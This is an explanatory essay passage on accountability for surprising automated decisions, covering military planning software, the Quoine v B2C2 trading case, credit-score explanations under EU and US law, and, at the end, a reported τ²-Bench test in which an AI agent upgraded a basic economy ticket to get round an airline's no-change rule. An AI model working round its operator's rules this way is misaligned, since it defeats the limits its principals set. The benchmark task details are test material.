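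### Can a commander pass on her responsibility?

American military doctrine holds that a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for what her command does. She is accountable mostly to superiors who can remove her. Simpson's argument leaves this accountability largely intact. He accepts that the commander would "ultimately be accountable" for the consequences of her decision, but he thinks blame can move to the institution.

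Criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of crimes their forces commit if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps in response. Losing a tank in a lawful attack isn't a crime, so this rule would not apply to Simpson's example.

The law on protecting civilians is a more serious difficulty for him. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. A commander can't make that judgment if she doesn't know what the tank is supposed to achieve. The program's general success rate won't help her, because the judgment is about one particular attack. She needs at least enough explanation to weigh the tank's advantage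 against the danger to people living in the town.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the moral burden must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. But he also thinks a commander may do wrong by refusing AI that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian harm. Rejecting every surprising plan would therefore not free her from moral responsibility, although it might be easier to defend at an inquiry.

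### Soldiers and patients

Simpson considers an objection from medicine. Some ethicists oppose treatment advice that nobody can explain, even if it produces better results, because it leaves patients unable to take part in decisions about their own care. Simpson agrees that patients may refuse such advice and accept a worse outcome, since the risk is theirs. But soldiers agreed to obey orders and face danger when they joined, and their commander must pursue her objective at the least risk to them and to civilians. If her army knows that the program's plan would do this better, he says, she has a duty to follow it even if nobody can explain it.

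The comparison holds only partly for volunteers, because they agreed only to risks that the campaign requires. To show that a risk was necessary, the commander has to give some explanation of why. Simpson limits the comparison to professional armies, so it doesn't cover conscripts. Nor does it cover the civilians in the town, who never agreed to any risk.

Explaining a plan also helps troops adapt it, a practical use that Simpson's contrast between campaign outcomes and "softer" values leaves out. A tank crew that finds a street blocked after losing radio contact can adapt better if it knows not only its route but also that it has to reach the bridge before the enemy finishes digging in.

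The duty also depends on the army knowing that the program's plan is better. Simpson says elsewhere in the chapter that nobody can know this about a surprising plan, either before or after the battle. He could mean that the army knows the program is better on average, but that assumes its record in exercises would hold against a real enemy, which he has given good reasons to doubt. So the duty would seldom apply to the plans that surprise commanders most.

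### Sparrow and meaningful human control

The best-known argument against giving such decisions to machines comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought we owe this to the people we kill, because using a weapon when nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes treats their lives as if they hardly mattered.

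Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It reached this decision by its own reasoning, not through a malfunction. The programmers are not responsible if they warned that the machine might choose wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they could have predicted or controlled its choices. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, as officers do when they order an artillery barrage, but Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible is unfair when the choice really was the machine's. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

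Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. With planning software, a commander approves the plan, so she might also be responsible. But if her approval counts for as little as Simpson suggests, Sparrow's argument could count against planning software too. Simpson avoids this by holding the institution responsible. That seems right if the institution knew that some plans would fail and decided the risk was worth taking, even if it didn't foresee the tank plan in particular.

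The weakness of this solution is that an institution consists of many people who each did a small part of the work. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) draw attention to an easily overlooked group, the "integrators" who connect a system's developers with its military users. If developers, integrators, testers and officials can each point to somebody else, bereaved families may find nobody who will explain what happened, even if the institution as a whole is responsible. Appointing one official in advance to answer for the authorisation would help.

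Supporters of "meaningful human control" agree with Simpson that holding down a button isn't enough, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They want militaries to use only systems whose behaviour the person in charge understands well enough to make a real decision. For planning software, this would mean rejecting any plan whose basis the commander can't examine. This would keep her responsible, but the army would have to give up plans that are good for reasons nobody can explain.

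The loss from that would depend on how often such plans succeed, and no army appears to have published figures. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, see promise in these systems but warn that commanders need to understand the systems' limits. Until someone counts the surprising plans separately, there is a good case for requiring the program to list its main assumptions, at least when there is time to check them.

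### What the rules require

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to a summary by the department, now called the Department of War, designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Before use, a system must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions.

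An article in War on the Rocks says the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It treats human judgment mainly as the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for not clarifying the phrase about judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the United States left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The Just Security article also says it is unclear where the directive would place AI that proposes courses of action to a commander. Simpson's tank plan may therefore fall outside the rules, since people would drive the tank and fire its gun.

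The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The memorandum's clause on commanders' accountability concerns civil liberties and privacy, not battle plans. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent a letter asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

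A Senate committee has proposed more specific duties. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft defence bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers would have to check that systems work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", the test that Simpson's argument implies is needed. These requirements will not be binding unless Congress enacts the bill.

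In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human judgment and control, but that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An investigator would need a system to have these properties to work out why it made a surprising decision.

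The text is not a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a review conference in November gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but such a ban might not cover a surprising plan that soldiers carry out with ordinary weapons.

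If responsibility moves from commanders to testers and regulators, as Simpson expects, those bodies need the staff and authority to bear it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously once in use. The Senate draft would give the testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

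The Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. A council that coordinates the same work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendation to fix the staff shortage, but officials said they did not expect to fill the vacancies while the office that runs the division is being reorganised.

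## Trading software that made an unexpected profit: Quoine v B2C2

Companies that trade by computer often learn of a trade only after it is over. On the night of 19 April 2017, a program owned by the English trading company B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. That was roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019) and again in the Singapore Court of Appeal (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020), where one of the five judges dissented.

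### How the order book emptied

B2C2 was a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Quoine was one too, and made about 98% of the market-making trades on its own exchange. Its program based its prices on those on other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine's staff changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to the outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the program's warning messages were switched off.

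Over the next six days the remaining orders ran out. Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Quoine's software used the prices still on offer to check whether they could repay. Once few offers remained, it calculated that their collateral was too small and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, however high. The purchases for Pulsar began at just under 0.04 bitcoin per ether, used up Quoine's last old orders and then climbed through other traders' offers to 1 bitcoin. After that, the cheapest ether for sale was B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

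B2C2's program normally calculated its price from the 20 best offers on the exchange, ignoring very small ones. Too few offers would have made the program stop, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had added a preset selling price of 10 bitcoin for use when the program could find no better information.

### One trade in numbers

An earlier ruling in the same case, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), records an ordinary sale from that evening. At 23:29:35, B2C2 sold 46.8384 ether at 0.03969496 bitcoin each and received

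46.8384 × 0.03969496 ≈ 1.86 bitcoin

The first of the disputed orders followed 23 minutes later. At the preset price, the same amount of ether would have brought in

46.8384 × 10 ≈ 468.38 bitcoin

which is 252 times as much. B2C2's software internally valued an ether at $50 and a bitcoin at $1,200. At those rates, the disputed trades exchanged about $15,500 of ether for $3.7 million of bitcoin. (The trial judge counted seven trades and the Court of Appeal 13, but they agreed on the total.)

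The program limited the size of its orders, but it measured size by multiplying the quantity of ether by $50, regardless of price. An order for 46.8384 ether therefore counted as about $2,340 whether it brought in 1.86 bitcoin or 468. More seriously, Quoine's software did not check whether customers could pay. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange took more than 3,000 from it.

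### In what sense was the result correct?

The trades met the program's objective, since Boonen had wanted a price so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted. They also followed the exchange's rules, under which customers would get the best available price and filled orders were irreversible. They made B2C2 a large profit, which Quoine later took back.

However, the price of 10 bitcoin for one ether was absurd on the evidence available at the time, and the program had not detected anything about the market that people had missed. The case is therefore a poor example of Simpson's unpredictable brilliance, but it is a useful test of who may keep the gains from a success that nobody planned.

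The trades surprised everyone involved, including Boonen, who had typed in the price. He first checked for errors, then thought something incredible must have happened in the market. At 6:15 the next morning he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Pulsar's co-founder considered the trades plainly invalid.

The program's behaviour was fairly easy to explain afterwards, because experts for both sides could study how it worked and agreed on how it calculated its prices. They disagreed about what some features of the code showed about Boonen's intentions, and the case depended largely on those intentions.

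### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract?

A bad bargain is normally binding. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that party behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a party knew or ought to have known, but no human knew about these trades until they were over.

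Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting in person on an exchange floor, where nobody would have agreed to pay 10 bitcoin. The trial judge and the appeal majority both rejected this as artificial. The parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to review the results.

The trial judge looked instead at what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority agreed, reasoning that such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the price originated with him. But they also took into account anything he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trade. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault and profit from it by leaving the program running.

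Critics of the trial judgment had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake nobody has made yet, so companies that trade by computer might never have the required knowledge. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

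The evidence on this was mixed. Boonen knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at the preset price. He first set that price close to infinity, then reduced it to the equivalent of 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 to 10. Quoine's expert thought he had done this to make a sale more likely. Boonen accepted that he had wanted a price exchanges would not reject. But he also said that a single figure no longer suited all the currencies B2C2 traded, and that a lower one gave better protection against bugs in his own software. He changed the program on 13 April, the day of Quoine's password error, but the judge accepted that this was a coincidence.

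The judge found that Boonen had thought a sale at 10 bitcoin possible but unlikely, and had never considered customers who traded with borrowed ether. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judge called this opportunistic but not "sinister", although he found the question of Boonen's knowledge the "most troubling" part of the case. The Singapore Court of Appeal added that Boonen had sent an urgent email about a breakdown when a faulty order arrived, which he would hardly have done if he had set a trap for such orders.

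That finding seems fair, but the test behind it is very lenient. A programmer who expected faults to cause 95 out of 100 sales at an extreme price could still say that a mistaken party was not the only possible buyer. The test also favours programmers who give little thought to how such a sale might happen. Asking what Boonen ought to have known should correct for this, but the trial judge asked what a reasonable person with Boonen's reasons and motives would have known, which left little room for a different answer.

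Besides the test, the majority had another ground for rejecting Quoine's defence. They held that the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract, because their error was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance would have allowed a court to set the trades aside if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that only a fundamental error could explain them, provided this did not harm third parties. Boonen's email made this easy to decide. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could quickly see that the market had not moved. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Lord Mance wrote, and he did not think that people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

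He objected that the majority's approach left out market conditions at the time of the trade, which are usually central to deciding whether someone has made a mistake. Under that approach, Quoine would have needed to show either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or that every conceivable sale at his price would be a mistake.

The two approaches give different answers only when nobody foresaw the problem. The table covers only cases where the mistake is serious enough for the law to recognise and cancelling the trade would not harm a third party.

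| Situation | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer chose the price to exploit other traders' faults | Can be cancelled | Can be cancelled |
| The operator learned of a fault before the trade and left the program running to profit from it | Can be cancelled | Can be cancelled |
| Nobody foresaw the fault, but the trade is obviously an error | Stands | Can be cancelled |
| The price is extreme because the market really has moved | Stands | Stands |

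The best argument for the majority is that traders need to know a completed sale will stand, and an exchange can protect itself with a clause letting it reverse abnormal trades. Other exchanges had such clauses, and Quoine added one in September 2017. The trial judge listed seven precautions Quoine had failed to take, and he did not regard B2C2's gain as an unjustified windfall. Lord Mance answered that the law of mistake has always protected people who could have protected themselves by contract. He added that the same problem would arise without any carelessness if a mouse ate through a cable.

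On these facts Lord Mance has the better argument, because cancelling the trades would have cost B2C2 only a profit it had done nothing to earn. But trades become harder to undo as software passes the proceeds on. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court, B2C2's systems had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted. Nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, but similar sales might do so in another case.

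Lord Mance's test also carries a risk for surprising but correct decisions, because experts sometimes mistake a good decision for an error, as Michael Redmond apparently did when he first saw move 37. A company whose program made a bold trade and lost might claim that the trade was an obvious malfunction. Lord Mance limits this risk by requiring a real mistake that any reasonable trader would recognise. A price 250 times the market rate easily meets that requirement, but a price 25% above it probably would not.

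The judge left B2C2 to claim damages instead of the bitcoin itself. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the trial that he thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine buy the coins again.

### Would the reasoning work for a program that learns?

Both courts stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, which they defined as always producing the same output from the same input. The Singapore Court of Appeal added that the program could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. These are different properties. A trained neural network can always produce the same output from the same input even though nobody chose that output. A program that picks at random between two prices is not deterministic, but its programmer knows both prices.

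The majority's reasoning depends mainly on the second property. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 himself, so a court could ask him why. The trial judge compared the software to a kitchen blender and deliberately left open how the law should treat an artificial intelligence that might "have a mind of its own".

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a program to maximise profit, using records of past trading. In those records, when an exchange closes customers' positions and few offers are left, the customers sometimes pay absurdly high prices. The program learns to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever the order book is nearly empty. Its developers chose the objective, the data and any limits on its orders, but they didn't choose that price and may not know that the program behaves this way.

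If a court looked only at what the developers knew and intended, the company would keep the money, even though its program had learned to profit from other people's mistakes. The company would be in a stronger position than B2C2, whose programmer had to defend his choice of price under long cross-examination. It would also have a reason not to look closely at what its program had learned.

The majority's approach can be extended to deal with some of this. It already counts what the people running a program learn before the trade. If test results or trading records show that the program profits from other traders' breakdowns, a company that leaves it running knows much the same as a programmer who planned this. A court could also consider what reasonable testing would have revealed, much as courts in negligence cases consider what a developer could have foreseen. The developers could test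 the program on a nearly empty order book and see what price it quotes, without understanding how it chose that price. If the program keeps learning, they would have to repeat the test and save earlier versions, or nobody could later establish how it would have behaved on the night in question.

The requirement that only a mistaken party would accept the price is harder to meet. Even if the company's records showed that 95% of its extreme sales came from faults, the other 5% would give it a defence. A court would probably have to relax the requirement, so that it is enough if a party accepting the price would nearly always be mistaken. Lord Mance's test would not need relaxing, because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader, not on how the program came to make it.

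### Proposals for reform

Law reformers have made more progress on deciding who a program's trade should be attributed to than on deciding whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template for national legislation from the United Nations' trade law commission. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This rule applies even if the outcome is unexpected, so under it B2C2 could not have disowned its program's sales if they had gone badly. But Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, including any rule about mistake, and a separate article covers unexpected actions. Kern (2025) notes that UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce did not address autonomous actions by AI.

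Businesses can also settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. Contract terms suit exchanges well because every customer has to accept them before trading, and Quoine might have avoided the dispute with a clear term.

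The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper for England and Wales, covers both adaptive systems and the mental element that many legal claims require. According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper warns of "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does, and of the difficulty of proving that a person had the necessary knowledge. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, is less concerned, concluding that AI "poses no special difficulty" as the subject matter of a contract (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*). That is plausible for a contract to buy AI software, but less reassuring about contracts that AI systems make, since the Singapore judges disagreed even about a program that could not learn.

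## Credit refusals and the right to an explanation

In the Quoine case, experts for both sides could study the trading program and agree on how it had set its prices, but someone who fails an automated credit check usually learns only the result. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. The refusal would surprise most people, given the sum, but nobody can say whether it was correct, because without the contract she had no payments to make or miss.

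Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the company had sent her showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

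The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what explanation the company had to give her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

### What the company has to explain

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must help them understand which of their data it used and how those data led to the result. The main purpose is to let them contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

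A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, nor is a description of every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand either. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule. The customer could have used these to check the company's account. A short explanation is easier to understand, but the recipient cannot tell whether it is true. The CJEU dealt with part of this problem by requiring the company to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to the customer.

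A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

This arrangement is sensible because an authority that has the model can check the explanation against it. But the authority needs people who can do that, and the Vienna court had to bring in an expert. The CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after the customer's first victory.

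### Accurate for thousands and wrong for one

A program with accurate scores can still refuse many people who would have paid, though a company might reply that this accuracy makes it unnecessary to give customers reasons. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for a contract. The program accepts 9,000 of them, of whom 2% fail to pay, and refuses the other 1,000, of whom 30% would have failed to pay. It is right about 8,820 of the people it accepts and 300 of those it refuses, or 91.2% overall. The program is useful because the people it refuses are 15 times as likely to default as those it accepts, but 700 of the people it refuses would have paid.

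For most of the 700, the program made a reasonable estimate from correct data but turned out to be wrong. But suppose that in 20 cases it used false data, such as a debt belonging to somebody with the same name, and that all 20 people would have paid. Correcting those errors would raise the program's accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4%. The company would probably not notice the difference, especially as it never learns whether the people it refuses would have paid.

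A person who has been confused with somebody else can spot the mistake at once, but only if the company tells her that a debt counted against her. The system's overall accuracy rate doesn't help her, because it is the same whether her own data were right or wrong.

### One refusal, several explanations

There are two main kinds of after-the-fact explanation for a score. Feature attribution shows how much each factor raised or lowered it. A counterfactual explanation, the kind the CJEU suggested, describes a change in the person's data that would have led to a different result. Both can be accurate and still give a customer quite different impressions.

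Suppose a phone company calculates

score = 300 + 10 × income + 15 × years at address − 40 × missed payments

where income is in hundreds of euros a month, and accepts anyone who scores at least 500. Anna earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 200 + 30 − 40 = 490, so the company refuses her.

To say how much each factor counted, the company has to compare Anna with other applicants. On average, applicants earn €2,400, have lived at the same address for six years and have missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 610. Those who only just passed earn €1,800 on average, with three years at their address and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 505.

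| Factor | Anna | Points compared with the average applicant | Points compared with those who just passed | Change that would have been enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | −40 | +20 | €100 more |
| Years at address | 2 | −60 | −15 | One more year |
| Missed payments | 1 | −20 | −20 | No missed payment |
| Total | 490 | −120 | −15 | |

In the first comparison, the main reason for the refusal is the short time at her address. In the second, it is the missed payment, and her income counts in her favour. The company could also tell her, truthfully, that she would have passed with €100 more a month. All three explanations describe the same formula correctly, but each names a different factor.

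The choice matters if Anna wants to contest the decision. The missed payment might be somebody else's. Without it she would have scored 530 and got the contract, but if the company mentions only her income, she won't find out about the mistake in her file. The company should therefore list all the data it used and every change that would have been enough on its own, which takes three lines for a formula this short.

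Attribution is harder when factors interact. Suppose the company also deducts 30 points from anyone who has both missed a payment and lived at the same address for less than three years. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the factors in every possible order and averages their effects. It would assign 15 points to each factor. This split is fair, but it understates the effect of correcting one factor, because removing either would restore all 30 points.

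Counterfactual explanations may suggest a change that is no use to the person. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of telling a refused borrower that she doesn't have enough collateral. The change may also no longer be enough by the time she has made it. If the company raises its pass mark to 520, Anna can earn the extra €100 and still be refused.

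### When the explanation describes a different model

So far the formula has been the company's real model. But companies may use models too complicated to write out as a formula. One way to explain such a model is to build a simple imitation of it and explain the imitation, much as the AI Clinician's developers did for its treatment advice.

Suppose Anna's formula is an imitation of this kind. The real model refused her because she lives in a postal district where many past customers failed to pay. People in that district also tend to earn less and move more often, so the formula matches the real model's decision for 95% of applicants without using the district.

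| Change to Anna's data | Formula | Real model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses (490) | Refuses |
| €100 more income a month | Accepts (500) | Refuses |
| No missed payment | Accepts (530) | Refuses |
| Different postal district | Refuses (490) | Accepts |

Every explanation in the earlier table would now be wrong, although each would sound as reasonable as before. People expect a credit check to consider income and missed payments, so Anna would have no reason to be suspicious. The 95% agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right either, because two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. Professionals who explained move 37 after the game could likewise give good reasons that AlphaGo had never computed.

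Research on how people use explanations gives little reason to expect them to notice. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which even people with a background in AI misused explanations, and others in which people relied too heavily on a program's advice, partly because they trusted its explanations too much. By contrast, the intensive-care doctors in the sepsis simulation gave the explanations no extra attention when the advice was unsafe. Lima and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a program's decision. The maps don't show how the program used those parts, so people may think they understand the decision when they don't.

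The best way to check a counterfactual explanation is to change the applicant's data as the explanation describes and run the real model again, as engineers can do with a self-driving car's recording. An authority could do this for a sample of refusals without understanding how the model works. A company that generated its explanations from the real model would pass easily.

Another solution, which Lima and colleagues prefer, is to use a model simple enough to explain without a second model that imitates it. The simpler model may be less accurate, but for a phone contract at €10 a month the loss would probably be small.

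### Specific reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. CDIA, a trade association for the credit-reporting industry, quotes the regulation's official commentary as requiring lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if a factor's relationship to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant".

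Suppose a model learns that people who apply between two and five in the morning default twice as often as others. Few loan officers would have thought of this. If the lender refused an applicant for this reason, it would have to tell her so, however odd it sounded. She could then dispute the recorded time if she had actually applied at noon, but only someone with the lender's records could test whether the pattern was real.

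A lender must give the main reasons for a refusal, but it can choose which comparison to use to identify them. The commentary accepts comparisons with all applicants or with those who only just passed, so the lender could put either Anna's address or her missed payment first. The choice matters less if the notice lists several reasons, since both would then appear.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In a later statement, the CFPB summarised its position that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models make those reasons hard to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action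 notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that lenders could not rely on the checklist when its reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. Under the circular, ticking a box was enough only if the reason was specific and was one of the main reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But customers can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current view that complexity is no excuse, and lenders may reasonably expect less enforcement.

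### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act* summarises this as a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

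The GDPR right that the Austrian customer used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a bank employee makes after looking at a score. This wider coverage adds less for credit than it seems, because the CJEU ruled in 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 may be more useful for placing the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. In the Austrian case that would have been the phone company, which could not have left all the explaining to Dun & Bradstreet. However, a formula written by hand, like the one for Anna, may not count as AI under the Act.

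It is less clear when the right takes practical effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but only those in the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August.

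The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the date these rules start to apply to systems such as credit scoring. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, though a customer could answer that Article 86 refers to a list of systems that is already part of the Act. The customer's reading seems slightly better, since the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The Omnibus also confirms a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market whose design doesn't change, which might let a company with an old scoring system avoid the duty for longer. Neither the postponement nor the grace period affects the GDPR right.

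### Can an explanation shift the blame?

Lima and colleagues worry that explanations can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. People usually decide whether to blame somebody by looking at that person's reasons. A program that gives reasons may therefore seem to deserve blame itself, drawing attention away from the company that built it.

Counterfactual explanations can also shift blame to the person affected. Telling Anna that she would have passed with another year at her address makes the refusal sound like her own doing, although she chose neither the factors nor the pass mark. Blame that belongs to the program's developers can also fall on the people who use it, such as a phone shop employee who passes on the refusal, because they are closest to the decision. Lima and colleagues add that a company could deliberately encourage both shifts in blame, since it decides what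 the explanations say.

Their evidence is mostly indirect. They cite studies in which people blamed programs for harm, including one in which people blamed programs that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed judges. But they did not test whether people blame a program more when it explains its decision, or blame a refused applicant more after reading a counterfactual explanation. Both effects are plausible, and an experiment could measure them fairly easily.

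Even if the effects are real, withholding explanations would not return responsibility to those who should bear it. The Austrian customer got almost no explanation, which mainly protected the company. Lima and colleagues themselves consider explanations necessary. They want developers to accept specific duties before a system goes into use, record their choices at each stage, and answer to binding law.

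The wording of an explanation can also help hold a company accountable. "You would have passed with no missed payments" and "we refused you because we deduct 40 points for a missed payment" contain much the same information, but the second makes it clear that the company set the rule. An explanation also makes the company more accountable when it is owed to someone who can contest the decision, as the GDPR provides.

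Lima and colleagues have a stronger point about the burden of proof. A right to an explanation leaves each refused person to find the fault in her own case, and some faults can't be seen in a single case. Anna can recognise a missed payment that isn't hers, but she can't tell from her explanation whether the company refuses women more often than equally reliable men. To find that out, a regulator would need the company's records of everyone it refused and some evidence of which of them would have paid. The company could provide that evidence by accepting a small random sample of the people who fail its check. If it accepted 100 of them on a €10-a-month contract and 30 never paid, it would lose €300 a month.

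## An AI agent that found a route its rules did not foresee

An AI agent built on a language model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, whereas a credit company explains a refusal afterwards, if at all. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published part of such a record in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. It came from a test in which the company's new model played an airline's customer service agent. The airline did not allow changes to its cheapest tickets, so the model decided to upgrade the customer's ticket and then change the flights, which the test counted as a failure.

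The task comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), which measures whether agents can help customers while following a company's rules. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change bookings in a simulated database. The agent's instructions are to be helpful and always follow the policy. In this task, *τ²-Bench* expected the agent to refuse.

### What the policy allowed

Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights "cannot be modified". Customers with other tickets can change flights if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. Under a separate rule, all reservations, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights" unless the customer has already flown part of the trip. The customer pays any increase in price and gets back any decrease.

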